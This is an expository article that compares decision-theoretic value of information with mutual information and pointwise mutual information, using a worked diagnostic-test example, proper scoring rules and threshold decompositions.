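# Mutual information and pointwise mutual information as measures of the value of information

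## How can a test be scored in utility and in bits?

In decision theory, the value of information is how much utility a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning something before choosing an action. In communication theory, mutual information measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about one quantity an observer can expect to lose by seeing another. Both can score a medical test, a sample from a factory's output, a survey or a sensor reading. People who choose tests sometimes compute the bits even though they care about the utility, mostly because the bits are easier to calculate. Mutual information is the average of pointwise mutual information, which scores a single result against a single state of the world.

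### One patient, two actions, one test

A doctor sees a patient who may have a certain illness. Whether the patient is ill is the hidden variable, or state, which matters to the decision but which the doctor cannot observe directly. The doctor's belief is a probability distribution over the hidden variable, and with only two states, one number specifies it. The doctor's starting belief, called the prior, is P(ill) = 0.2.

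A doctor can either treat a patient or not. Treating an ill patient has a utility of +75, treating a well one has a utility of -25 (side effects, expense, a wasted month), and not treating has a utility of 0 either way. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states. If the probability of illness is 0.2, the expected utility of treatment is 0.2 × 75 - 0.8 × 25 = -5, which is worse than 0, so a doctor who has to decide now does not treat. If p is the probability of illness, the two actions have equal expected utility when 75p = 25(1 - p), at p = 0.25. Treatment is better when p is higher.

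The usual justification for weighing outcomes in this way is a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, a person whose preferences meet a few conditions of coherence chooses as if maximising expected utility under one particular set of probabilities. The theorem determines the probabilities uniquely but leaves the zero point and unit of the utilities free, so multiplying 75 and 25 by ten does not change what the doctor should do.

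Suppose the doctor can now use a yes-or-no test, called A. Its sensitivity, the probability of a positive result when the disease is present, is 90%. Its specificity, the probability of a negative result when the disease is absent, is 80%. Of 1,000 patients like this one, about 200 are ill, and 180 of those test positive. Of the 800 who are well, 160 also test positive. A positive result therefore raises the doctor's belief that the patient is ill from 0.2 to 180/340 = 0.529. The 660 negative results include only 20 ill patients, so a negative result lowers the belief to 20/660 = 0.030.

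Bayes' rule is this same count written with probabilities:

P(state given result) = P(state) × P(result given state) / P(result)

The belief that comes out is the posterior.

### The score in utility

The value of information of a test, VoI for short, is the expected utility of deciding after its result, minus the expected utility of deciding without it. For test A the sum is short. A positive result puts the belief above 0.25, so the doctor treats. A negative one leaves it far below, so the doctor does not. Treatment therefore reaches 18% of all patients who are ill and 16% who are well, and

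VoI = 0.18 × 75 - 0.16 × 25 = 9.5

against the 0 that the doctor gets without testing.

Two Harvard Business School professors, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), developed the general method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* and called it preposterior analysis. It consists of finding the best action under the posterior for each possible test result, then averaging the resulting utilities, weighted by the probability of each result. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) brought the idea to engineers. The figure of 9.5 excludes the cost of the test. Raiffa and Schlaifer treat that cost separately from the payoff of the action because in many problems the two can be added in a common unit. For example, the director of a clinic who is considering a new drug might measure both in patients cured. If test A costs 3 in the doctor's units, its net gain is 6.5.

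The same book defines an ideal experiment that would reveal the state exactly. With it the doctor would treat only the fifth of patients who are ill, for an expected utility of 0.2 × 75 = 15. This is the value of perfect information, and no test can be worth more. The limit is easy to compute and can rule out some plans immediately. If a test cost 2 each time, for example, a plan to run it more than seven times would cost more than the results could be worth.

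Opportunity loss gives another way to calculate the 9.5, which will matter for the comparison with bits. Raiffa and Schlaifer define the opportunity loss of an action as the gap between its utility and the utility of the best action for the true state. A doctor who treats nobody loses 75 on each ill patient, or an average of 15 across all patients. With test A, the doctor still misses the 2% of patients who are ill but test negative (0.02 × 75 = 1.5) and treats the 16% who are well but test positive (0.16 × 25 = 4). The expected loss falls from 15 to 5.5, and this reduction of 9.5 is the VoI.

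A test's value depends heavily on the prior. Test A can change what the doctor does only if a positive result raises the belief to 0.25 or more and a negative one leaves it below 0.25, which holds for priors between about 0.07 and 0.73. A patient with a lower prior goes untreated even after a positive result, and one with a higher prior is treated even after a negative one, so in both cases the VoI is zero. The VoI is largest, at about 13.1, when the prior is 0.25. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives general expressions for the two limits, called the "testing" threshold and the "test-treatment" threshold. These expressions also account for the risks of the test, which narrow the range of priors where testing is worthwhile. Clinicians still learn the idea in this form, for example from the MSD Manual's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*.

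### Why free information does not hurt, and the conditions on that

Zero is also the lowest possible VoI, at least for a single agent who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. The doctor's problem shows why. Each cell below gives one action's contribution to expected utility from one result of test A. This is the joint probability of that result and each state, times the action's utility in that state, summed over the states.

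| | Positive result | Negative result | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.18 × 75 - 0.16 × 25 = 9.5 | 0.02 × 75 - 0.64 × 25 = -14.5 | -5 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the test the doctor has to pick a whole row, and the better row adds up to 0. With the test the doctor can pick the better cell in each column, which gives 9.5 + 0. Choosing column by column can never come out worse than choosing one row, because the doctor could always take the cells of that row. In symbols, write f(a, r) for the cell of action a and result r. Then

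sum over r of [max over a of f(a, r)] ≥ max over a of [sum over r of f(a, r)]

and the two sides are equal only when some one action is best after every result.

That inequality is the main step in a proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. The note answers a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A man thinking of betting on a horse named Eclipse knows that the champion jockey will ride it, and on that evidence the horse has a certain chance of winning. Later he learns much more, and the chance changes. If each number is correct relative to its own evidence, why should he prefer the second as a guide to betting? Good's reply is that a bettor who uses the fuller evidence has at least as high an expected utility. Torsell finds the theorem earlier, in Savage's 1954 book, and a close forerunner of it in a 1931 paper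 by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Ramsey's two-page note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990) is earlier still, and was unpublished when he died in 1930.

The proof uses Bayes' rule once. After a result r, the doctor ranks the actions using the posterior probabilities P(s given r), while the table uses the weights P(s) × P(r given s). These weights are the posterior probabilities multiplied by P(r), so the ranking is the same and the doctor picks the best cell in the column. A doctor who updated in some other way might pick a worse cell, and then the test could lower expected utility.

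The theorem also assumes that observing is free in every sense and changes neither the states nor the value of the actions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false", and it can fail when those conditions don't hold. A patient may lose sleep over a result. An insurer who knows that a customer has taken a genetic test may withdraw an offer, leaving the customer worse off even though the test cost nothing. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result also doesn't hold in general for agents who have only ranges of probabilities, under the plausible decision theories on offer for them. The doctor in the running example has an exact prior of 0.2, and the example assumes that testing doesn't distress the patient or affect their insurance, so the VoI of any test here is zero or more.

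### The score in bits

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948, for problems of sending messages over noisy lines. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, explains it through surprise. Learning that an event of probability p has happened carries a surprise of -log2(p) bits: one bit for a fair coin that lands heads, three bits for an event with a chance of one in eight. Entropy is the surprise to expect, on average, when the truth comes out:

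H = - sum over s of P(s) × log2 P(s)

In Benish's example, four diseases have probabilities 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, so the entropy is 1.75 bits. That is also the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the disease if the questioner asks about the most likely one first.

For the doctor's prior of 0.2, the entropy is 0.722 bits. A negative result on test A lowers it to 0.196 bits, while a positive result raises it to 0.998 bits because the patient's probability becomes 0.529, which is close to 0.5. Weighting these two entropies by the probabilities of the results gives an expected entropy after the test of 0.34 × 0.998 + 0.66 × 0.196 = 0.468 bits.

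Mutual information, MI, is the expected fall in the entropy of the hidden variable from seeing the result. For test A it is 0.722 - 0.468, or 0.2535 bits with the rounding taken out. Single results can raise the entropy, as the positive one does here, but the average over results never does, so MI is never negative. It reaches zero only when the result and the state are independent, and its ceiling is the entropy of the prior, which a perfect test would remove entirely. Written out, the formula is

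MI = sum over s and r of P(s, r) × log2 [ P(s, r) / (P(s) × P(r)) ]

Swapping s and r leaves the mutual information unchanged, so it can also be calculated as how much the state would tell us about the result. The results of test A have an entropy of 0.925 bits, and knowing the state would reduce this to 0.671 bits on average. The difference is again 0.2535 bits, which is a useful check on the arithmetic.

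The utility score and the score in bits are both calculated by measuring how bad it is not to know the state, then subtracting the average value of that measure after the test.

| | Before the test | After test A, on average | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected opportunity loss (utility) | 15 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.722 | 0.468 | 0.2535 |

Test A removes 63% of the loss but only 35% of the entropy. Most of the difference comes from the patients who test positive. The doctor will treat them all, which is clearly right on average, but nearly a full bit of uncertainty about each patient remains, and all of it counts toward the entropy.

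### What one has to know to compute each score

Computing the MI of a yes-or-no test requires only its sensitivity, its specificity and the prior. Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti (2022) give the formula in *Fifty years of Shannon information theory*. Computing the VoI also requires the list of actions and a utility for every pair of action and state. Without the utilities of 75 and 25, test A would still have an MI of 0.2535 bits, but its VoI would be undefined.

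For that reason, MI appeals to people who run experiments with no particular decision in view, such as a physicist measuring a constant of nature or an astronomer with an hour of telescope time. The statistician Dennis Lindley made the case for it in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), where he derived the measure from Shannon's work and used it to design experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". By contrast, in the binomial example that Raiffa and Schlaifer worked through a few years later, an inspector samples manufactured items and has to accept or reject the whole lot, with a known amount of money at stake. Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues (2026), in *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance*, stress that Lindley proposed his measure as a criterion for comparing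 designs, not as a utility inside a formal decision problem.

Many users of MI have decisions to make but use it because they cannot write the utilities down. According to Casagrande and colleagues, information theory was first applied to medical diagnosis in a 1971 paper by Good and Card, who aimed to maximise the expected utility of the diagnostic process. They found utilities hard to estimate and proposed substitutes, including MI, which they called quasi-utilities. Manathunga and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in public health. A survey of how many people carry antibodies will inform decisions that nobody has defined yet, and the analyst would have to express the benefit of a better estimate and the cost of more blood samples in the same units. Their method sets a target width for the final interval around the estimate and chooses the cheapest sample likely to meet it, without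 using utility or MI.

A score in bits is computed without utilities, so it cannot reflect them. Benish gives the example of a patient with an even chance of survival. A report that the patient has died contains one bit, exactly as much as a report that a fair coin came up heads. Howard's 1966 paper starts from the same objection, that a theory built on probabilities alone cannot account for consequences. The doctor's problem gives a milder example. For a patient whose prior is 0.05, test A still has an MI of 0.077 bits, but its VoI is zero because even a positive result raises the probability only to 0.19, which is too low to justify treatment.

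### More than one test

Doctors often order a test, look at the result and order another. MI handles this neatly through the chain rule, which holds for any two tests:

MI of both results = MI of the first + MI of the second given the first

The last term is a conditional mutual information. It is the MI of the second test, computed from the posterior after each possible result of the first test and averaged over those results.

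Suppose that the doctor can run test A twice on the same patient, with errors that are independent given the patient's true state. After a positive first result, the doctor's belief that the patient has the disease is 0.529, and the second run has an MI of 0.398 bits. After a negative first result, the belief is 0.030, and the second run has an MI of only 0.048 bits because little uncertainty remains. On average, the second run adds 0.34 × 0.398 + 0.66 × 0.048 = 0.167 bits, which brings the total for both runs to 0.420 bits. This is less than twice the 0.2535 bits from a single run, because the second run partly repeats the first. Benish points out that the total can also exceed the sum of the separate figures. In an extreme case, an encrypted laboratory report and its key each have zero MI with the disease, but together they can settle the diagnosis.

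The VoI splits in the same way, provided that the second test starts from the belief the first produced. Two runs of test A are worth 11.35, with 9.5 from the first and 1.85 from the second. All of the 1.85 comes from patients who test positive and then negative, which lowers the belief to 0.123 and cancels the treatment. For a patient whose first result was negative, the second run provides a little information in bits but has no VoI, because a positive result would also bring the belief to 0.123, well below the treatment threshold of 0.25.

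The standard form for problems of this kind is a sequential decision model, in which the decision-maker starts each step with a belief and either takes a final action or chooses a test. After a test, the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to update the belief with the result, then starts the next step with the new belief.

Raiffa and Schlaifer already describe a "sequential mode of analysis", in which the decision-maker judges at each point whether another experiment is worth doing given the last result. Manathunga and colleagues apply the model week by week to an epidemic. The hidden variable is the state of the epidemic, the test is a week's batch of blood samples, and the size of next week's batch must be chosen before its results are known. When they ran the method retrospectively on Covid data from Canadian blood donors, the recommended batches were largest during the Omicron wave, when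 the forecasts were least certain. In *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), a neural network chooses each experiment based on earlier designs and results. Conditional MI measures the information each step is expected to yield, and these gains add up along the sequence, so one can judge a whole series of experiments by its total instead of picking the best next one each time. In the fullest models, the actions also change the hidden variable, as when a treatment cures the patient, and the decision-maker has to plan for both the effects of each step and what it will show.

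## For which decision is mutual information exactly the value of information?

Test A has a value of 9.5 in the doctor's treatment decision, but its mutual information is 0.2535 bits. Its VoI is 0.2535 in a different decision, where the doctor reports a probability distribution over the states and receives the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the true state. Statisticians call this payoff the log score. It is a scoring rule, meaning a payoff for reported distributions. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) traces the log score's use in statistics to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good.

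### A doctor who only reports a probability

Suppose a research registry asks the doctor for a probability q that the patient is ill. Once a definitive diagnosis arrives, the doctor receives log2(q) points if the patient was ill and log2(1 - q) points if not. The highest possible score is 0, for a doctor who gave the truth a probability of 1. A doctor who reported an even chance gets -1, and one who gave the truth a probability of 0 gets minus infinity.

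If the doctor's belief is p, the expected score of reporting q is

S(p, q) = p log2(q) + (1 - p) log2(1 - q)

Reporting q instead of p lowers the expected score by

S(p, p) - S(p, q) = p log2(p/q) + (1 - p) log2((1 - p)/(1 - q))

which is the KL divergence between the belief and the report. It is never negative, because ln(x) ≤ x - 1 for every positive x. In natural logarithms, minus the loss is p ln(q/p) + (1 - p) ln((1 - q)/(1 - p)), and this is at most (q - p) + (p - q) = 0, with equality only at q = p. The same argument works for any number of states. A doctor who believes 0.2 can expect -0.786 from reporting 0.1, -0.722 from reporting 0.2 and -0.759 from reporting 0.3.

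So the best report is the belief itself, and its expected score S(p, p) is minus the entropy of the belief. Without a test the doctor expects -0.722. With test A, the doctor reports 0.529 after a positive result and 0.030 after a negative one, for an average expected score of -0.468. The difference is 0.2535, and in general

VoI = entropy of the prior - expected entropy of the posterior = MI

In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) proves the same identity for algorithms that spend computing time before they return an answer. The proof requires the MI to be about the variable being reported. If the doctor reports only "ill" or "well", information about which strain the patient has does not count. A gambler who reinvests all winnings faces the same logarithmic payoff, measured in growth of capital instead of points.

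Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, derives mutual information differently, as the average score lost by treating two related variables as independent. For example, a clerk has to forecast both the state and the test result of every patient under the log score. The clerk knows that 20% are ill and 34% test positive, but treats illness and test results as independent. A colleague who knows their joint distribution scores 0.2535 bits more per patient, on average.

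### Why Bernardo singled out the log score

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, argued that there is a principled reason to use the log score as the payoff, which makes the identity more than a curiosity. Scientists rarely have a clear idea of what their results will be worth, so Bernardo treated the scientist's decision as which distribution to report and asked which payoffs would be reasonable for that decision. Only a logarithmic payoff satisfies his two conditions, given some smoothness.

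The payoff has to be strictly proper, which means that an honest report has a higher expected payoff than any other. Some natural payoffs are not strictly proper. If the payoff were the probability the doctor gave to the true state, a doctor who believes one of the two states has probability 0.2 would expect 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 from reporting 0.2 for that state and 0.8 from reporting 0.

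The payoff also has to be local, meaning that it may depend only on the probability the report gave to the true state, and not on how the report divided the rest. Suppose there are three possible diseases and the patient has the first. One doctor reported probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and another reported 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The log score is -1 for both doctors, but a score based on squared errors is -0.375 for the first and -0.5 for the second.

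These conditions are enough to make the payoff logarithmic. Let f(q) be the payoff when the report gave the true state probability q. At the best report, moving a little probability from one state to another cannot raise the expected payoff, so p f′(q) is the same for every state, where p is the state's probability in the belief and q is its probability in the report. Because honest reports are best, q = p at the best report, and x f′(x) has the same value at each probability x in the belief. With three states, one can vary the first probability, hold the second fixed and adjust the third to keep the total at 1. So x f′(x) must equal one constant A everywhere, which gives f(x) = A ln(x) + B.

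*Expected Information as Expected Utility*, a web essay that borrows Bernardo's title, shows that the VoI is A times the MI, so every choice of A ranks experiments in the same order. B cancels even if it differs from state to state. For example, a doctor might receive a bonus of 100 whenever the patient turns out to be ill, but a test does not change how often that happens on average, so the bonus does not affect the VoI.

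The argument needs at least three states. With only "ill" and "well", the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so every score is local and the squared-error score meets the conditions as well as the log score does. For continuous quantities the log score is again unique, but *Proper local scoring rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2011) gives other proper scores for the case where the payoff may also depend on the slope and higher derivatives of the reported density at the true value.

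According to the web essay, locality is harder to motivate than properness. Locality suits a scientist who considers all wrong hypotheses equally wrong better than it suits someone estimating the best dose of a drug. For the dose, a report that puts its remaining probability close to the true value is more useful than one that puts it far away, but the log score does not distinguish them.

### Every decision problem has its own entropy

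The statistician Morris DeGroot took a more general view in 1962 and returned to it at a conference in Venice in 1984. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, credits Good with having discussed the log-score problem in 1969, ten years before Bernardo, and treats it as one example among many. For any decision problem, let V(p) be the expected utility of the best action for someone with belief p. In the treatment decision, treating has an expected utility of 75p - 25(1 - p) and not treating has 0, so

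V(p) = max(0, 100p - 25)

Each action gives a straight line, and V is the highest line at each probability, so V is convex, meaning that it can bend upwards but never downwards. A test replaces the prior with posteriors that average back to it: 0.34 × 0.529 + 0.66 × 0.030 = 0.2. Because V is convex, its average over the posteriors is never below its value at the prior, and the difference is the VoI. For test A, the VoI is 0.34 × 27.9 + 0.66 × 0 - 0 = 9.5.

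DeGroot gives three standard measures of certainty, each of which is the V of a different problem. With the log score, V is minus the entropy. If the decision is to estimate a number with squared-error loss, the best estimate is the mean and V is minus the variance. If the decision is to name the true state, with a payoff of 1 for being right, V is the probability of the most likely state. With "ill" coded as 1 and "well" as 0, test A lowers the variance of the doctor's belief from 0.160 to 0.104 on average. It raises the doctor's chance of naming the right state only from 0.80 to 0.82.

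Conversely, every well-behaved convex function comes from some decision problem. Savage published a construction in 1971, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) sets out for modern forecasters. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) gave a general treatment using convex analysis. In this construction, each belief q has an action, "report q", whose expected utility is the tangent to V at q. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, and the tangent at p meets the curve at p, so someone with belief p does best by reporting p. When V is minus the entropy, the tangent at q equals log2(q) where illness is certain and log2(1 - q) where health is certain, which is the log score.

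Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, use this correspondence to test whether a measure makes sense. They call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the expected utility lost by not knowing the state in some decision problem, and a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. When both come from the same problem, the expected fall in uncertainty always equals the expected information. Entropy pairs with KL divergence in this way, and variance with the squared shift of the mean. Test A shifts the mean by 0.329 or 0.170, and the expected squared shift is 0.056, which equals the fall in variance.

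DeGroot also pointed out that the chain rule holds for every V, correcting the claim by Lindley and others that it singles out mutual information. The rise in V from the prior to the final belief is the rise to the intermediate belief plus the rise from there to the final one, and the average rises add up in the same way. If the doctor runs test A twice and has to name the state, the first run adds 0.02 to the probability of being right and the second adds 0.11, for a total of 0.13.

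Unlike the other measures, mutual information is symmetric. When the payoff is 1 for a correct guess, for example, learning the result of test A adds 0.02 to the chance of guessing the state, but learning the state adds 0.16 to the chance of guessing the result (from 0.66 to 0.82).

### Mutual information as an average over treatment thresholds

DeGroot's picture makes it possible to say which practical decisions the log score stands for. Divide the doctor's utilities by 100, so that treating an ill patient is worth 0.75 and treating a well one -0.25. The threshold stays at 0.25. For any other threshold r between 0 and 1, the matching decision has utilities 1 - r for treating the ill, -r for treating the well, and 0 for not treating. A doctor with belief q pays for not knowing the state as follows:

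cost(q, r) = q(1 - r) if q ≤ r, since the doctor leaves the ill untreated

cost(q, r) = (1 - q)r if q > r, since the doctor treats the well

With q = 0.2 and r = 0.25 the cost is 0.15, the earlier opportunity loss of 15 divided by 100. Now add up the cost over all thresholds, giving each threshold the weight 1/(r(1 - r)):

∫₀¹ cost(q, r) / (r(1 - r)) dr

= (1 - q) ∫₀^q dr/(1 - r) + q ∫_q¹ dr/r

= -(1 - q) ln(1 - q) - q ln(q)

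The last line is the entropy of the belief in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At q = 0.2 the two terms are 0.179 and 0.322, which make 0.500 nats or 0.722 bits. Dividing the weight by ln 2 gives bits directly. The expected fall in a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected falls, so

MI = ∫₀¹ (VoI at threshold r) / (r(1 - r)) dr

For test A, only thresholds between 0.030 and 0.529 contribute to the mutual information, because outside that range the result never changes the treatment. Thresholds below the prior of 0.2 supply 0.123 of the 0.2535 bits. Doctors with these thresholds would treat everyone if there were no test, so they gain by not treating the patients who test negative. The remaining 0.130 bits come from thresholds above 0.2, where the test leads doctors to treat patients they otherwise wouldn't. The doctor's actual threshold of 0.25 is one of these.

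The weight is 4 at r = 0.5 and about 101 at r = 0.01 or 0.99. It is spread evenly over the logarithm of the odds, so thresholds with odds between 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 100 together carry as much weight as those between 1 to 10 and 1 to 1. Because the total weight is infinite, the integral is a weighted sum rather than an average when the stakes are equal at every threshold. It becomes an average if r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and the stakes change with r, so that treating an ill patient gains 1/r and treating a well one loses 1/(1 - r). At r = 0.01, for example, failing to treat an ill patient loses 100 and treating a well one loses about 1.

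This result comes from a general theorem that any proper score for a two-state question amounts to a choice of weights on decision thresholds, where the weight at threshold r is how sharply V bends there. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, introduced a way of comparing forecasters that covers all proper scoring rules and all simple two-action decisions. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, derives the link step by step and interprets the weight at r as the probability density of facing a decision with that threshold, times the expected stakes of that decision. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares this decomposition to the way a Fourier transform breaks a function into simple waves.

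| Decision | V(p) | Weight on thresholds | VoI of test A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a distribution for the log score | minus the entropy | 1/(r(1 - r)) | 0.2535 bits |
| Estimate the state with squared-error loss | minus the variance | the same everywhere | 0.056 |
| Name the state, 1 point if right | probability of the likelier state | all at 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Treat or do not treat | max(0, 100p - 25) | all at 0.25 | 9.5 |

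Weighting decision thresholds differently can reverse the ranking of two experiments. In Levinstein's example, a fan gives her team an even chance of winning. She can either learn who is pitching, which will move her belief to 0.75 or 0.25, or take a 20% chance of learning the final result and otherwise learn nothing. Under the log score, the pitcher's name is worth 0.189 bits and the chance of learning the result is worth 0.2 bits. Under the squared-error score, they are worth 0.0625 and 0.05, so the order reverses. Knowing the pitcher helps only people whose thresholds lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The chance of learning the result helps everyone a little, including people with extreme thresholds, to whom the log score gives the most weight.

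Levinstein doubts that any standard score fits a real person exactly. Someone deciding about fire insurance should care a lot about the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% risk, which resembles the log weighting, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million will hardly ever change what they do. The log score still keeps adding weight as the probability approaches zero. For rain, where the question is usually whether to take an umbrella, nearly all the weight belongs on middling probabilities. For medical classifiers, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) instead fixes the ratio of the costs of the two errors and averages over patient populations with different rates of disease.

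The integral applies only to two states. It can handle a third action, such as referring the patient to a specialist, which only adds another bend to V. With three or more states, a belief is no longer a single number that can lie above or below a threshold, and mutual information has no equally simple interpretation as a sum over thresholds.

### Arguments for the log score when the decision is unknown

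Someone who knows the likely decisions can choose the weights to match. Without that knowledge, they need a reason to prefer the logarithm, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* finds "no obvious reason" to prefer any one strictly proper score over the others. Two lines of work, one about uniqueness and the other about guarantees, try to provide a reason to prefer the logarithm.

Jiao and colleagues start from the same quantity as DeGroot, the expected loss without a piece of evidence minus the expected loss with it. They add one requirement, the Data Processing Axiom, which says that processing the hidden variable must not increase the benefit of the evidence if the processing keeps everything the evidence reveals about that variable. For example, if a test responds identically to two strains of a disease, recording both as the same strain must not make the test more valuable. With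 three or more states, mutual information is the only measure that satisfies the axiom, up to a constant factor. The proof considers states that the evidence cannot tell apart and requires that the benefit not depend on how probability is divided between them, which leads to a functional equation whose solutions are built from entropy.

This axiom looks mild, but it implies the chain rule and the symmetry of mutual information. It also rules out decisions like the doctor's. Suppose half of the ill patients have a severe strain, for which treatment is still worth 75, and half have a mild one that clears up by itself, so that treating it is worth -25. Test A detects both strains equally well. A positive result raises the probability of the severe strain to 0.265, just enough to justify treatment, and the VoI is 0.5. If someone records every mild case as severe, the calculated VoI rises to 9.5,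 which the axiom forbids, while the MI stays at 0.2535 bits. Jiao and colleagues prove that the axiom forces the measure to treat all states alike, apart from terms that cancel on average. That is reasonable for a general measure of how relevant one variable is to another, but a doctor whose patients stand to gain different amounts from treatment has no reason to accept it.

With two states the axiom is much weaker. It is satisfied by any convex function that stays the same when the two states are swapped, including variance and the probability of the likelier state as well as entropy.

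Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, offer a guarantee instead of a uniqueness proof. They work with losses, which are scores with the sign reversed, and with regret, the extra expected loss from reporting q when the true probability is p. For the log score the regret is the KL divergence. Their theorem concerns two-state losses that are strictly proper, smooth, convex in the report, and zero for a confident report that turns out to be right, plus a technical condition at the endpoints. For every such loss there is a constant C such that

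regret under that loss ≤ C × KL divergence

whatever p and q are. A forecaster who gets close to the truth by the log score is therefore close by all of these losses at once. The threshold weights show why. Convexity prevents a loss's weight from growing faster than 1/r near 0 or 1/(1 - r) near 1, so some multiple of the log weight exceeds it everywhere. Averaged over a test's results, the same inequality limits the VoI under any such loss to C times the MI in nats. For the squared-error loss any C above 1 will do, and test A obeys the limit easily, with a VoI of 0.056 against an MI of 0.176 nats.

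Painsky and Wornell tested the idea on 33,134 rain forecasts for Australian weather stations from three days in April 2016. The original forecasts had an infinite average log loss because it rained in a few cases where the forecast probability was zero. They then adjusted the forecasts with a simple formula, fitted to January's data to minimise log loss.

| | Wrong calls at the Bureau's threshold of 0.35 | Squared-error loss | Log loss |
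|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.0898 | 0.0676 | infinite |
| Adjusted forecasts | 0.0901 | 0.0675 | 0.234 |

The repair barely changed the other two measures, so the experiment supports the log score as a safe choice more than as a better one.

The theorem bounds the VoI only from above, so a test with little MI must have little value under these losses, but a test with a lot of MI may still have none. The conditions also exclude some losses that people use. The treatment decision has all its weight at one threshold, so its loss jumps there and is neither smooth nor strictly proper. A loss from boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers, fails the convexity condition because its weight, 1/(r(1 - r)) raised to the power 3/2, outgrows any multiple of the log weight as r approaches 0 or 1. Painsky and Wornell prove similar inequalities for more than two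 states, but these need further conditions and give no useful bound for some losses.

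## What does a single result say, and what is it worth?

VoI and MI are both averages over possible results, which is what the doctor needs when deciding whether to order test A. Once test A comes back positive, the doctor may ask how much this result revealed about the patient and how much it improved the decision. Each question has more than one reasonable answer. The answers to each question agree on average, but for a single result they can differ, even in sign.

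### One result and one state

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the probability of a state after a result with its probability before:

PMI(s, r) = log2 [ P(s given r) / P(s) ]

A positive result on test A raises the probability of illness from 0.2 to 0.529, a factor of 2.65. If the patient is ill, the PMI is log2(2.65) = 1.40 bits. If the patient is well, the same result lowered the probability of the true state from 0.8 to 0.471, and the PMI is -0.77 bits.

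| Patient and result | Share of patients | Probability of the true state before | After | PMI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive | 18% | 0.2 | 0.529 | 1.40 |
| Well, positive | 16% | 0.8 | 0.471 | -0.77 |
| Ill, negative | 2% | 0.2 | 0.030 | -2.72 |
| Well, negative | 64% | 0.8 | 0.970 | 0.28 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the shares, is 0.2535 bits, the MI of test A.

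A negative PMI means the result made the truth look less likely. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014), a review of information theory for the study of brains, calls such a result misinformative. Test A gives a misinformative result for 18% of patients, and the PMI is most negative for the 2% who are ill and test negative. PMI has no lower limit, but it cannot exceed -log2 P(s), because no probability can rise above 1. Here that upper limit is 2.32 bits for an ill patient and 0.32 bits for a well one.

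Fano (1961), in *Transmission of information*, called this log ratio "mutual information", and some information theorists still do. The IEEE Information Theory Society's *Mutual Information* page, for example, uses the term for the log ratio of a single pair and calls its mean "average mutual information". In linguistics, Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, applied the ratio to pairs of words. Words that appear together more often than chance would produce, such as "carbon dioxide", get a high score. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (Williams, 2022) reports that drug-safety researchers call the same quantity the "information component" and use it to look for links between drugs and adverse reactions.

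Williams also shows that PMI tends to be higher for rare events, using records of smallpox patients in Sheffield that the statistician Udny Yule analysed in 1912. Vaccinated patients made up 88% of the group, 10% of all patients died, and the PMI between being unvaccinated and dying was 2.30 bits. Williams then reweighted the table so that half the patients were vaccinated, without changing how strongly vaccination affected the odds of dying, and the PMI fell to 0.87. After a second reweighting, in which half the patients also died, it was 0.71. Over the same three tables, MI rose from 0.108 to 0.205 to 0.310.

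The same effect occurs in the doctor's example. For a patient with a prior of 0.02, a positive result on test A that turns out to be right has a PMI of 2.07 bits, more than the 1.40 at a prior of 0.2. Yet the result raises the probability of illness only to 0.084, so the doctor still does not treat. The bias is worse when estimates rest on few observations, since a single report of a rare reaction to a rarely used drug can produce a very large ratio. William DuMouchel's method for drug-safety data, which Williams describes, therefore pulls ratios based on small counts towards the typical value.

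### Two scores for a result when the state is unknown

When the result arrives, the doctor doesn't know which row of the table applies. One solution is to average the PMI over the states, using the posterior as weights. For a positive result this gives

0.529 × 1.40 - 0.471 × 0.77 = 0.383 bits

and for a negative one 0.187 bits. This average is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, and it measures how far the result moved the doctor's belief. Another solution is to ask how much uncertainty the result removed, by subtracting the entropy of the posterior from the entropy of the prior.

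| Score in bits | Positive result | Negative result | Average over results |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.2535 |
| Fall in entropy | -0.276 | 0.526 | 0.2535 |

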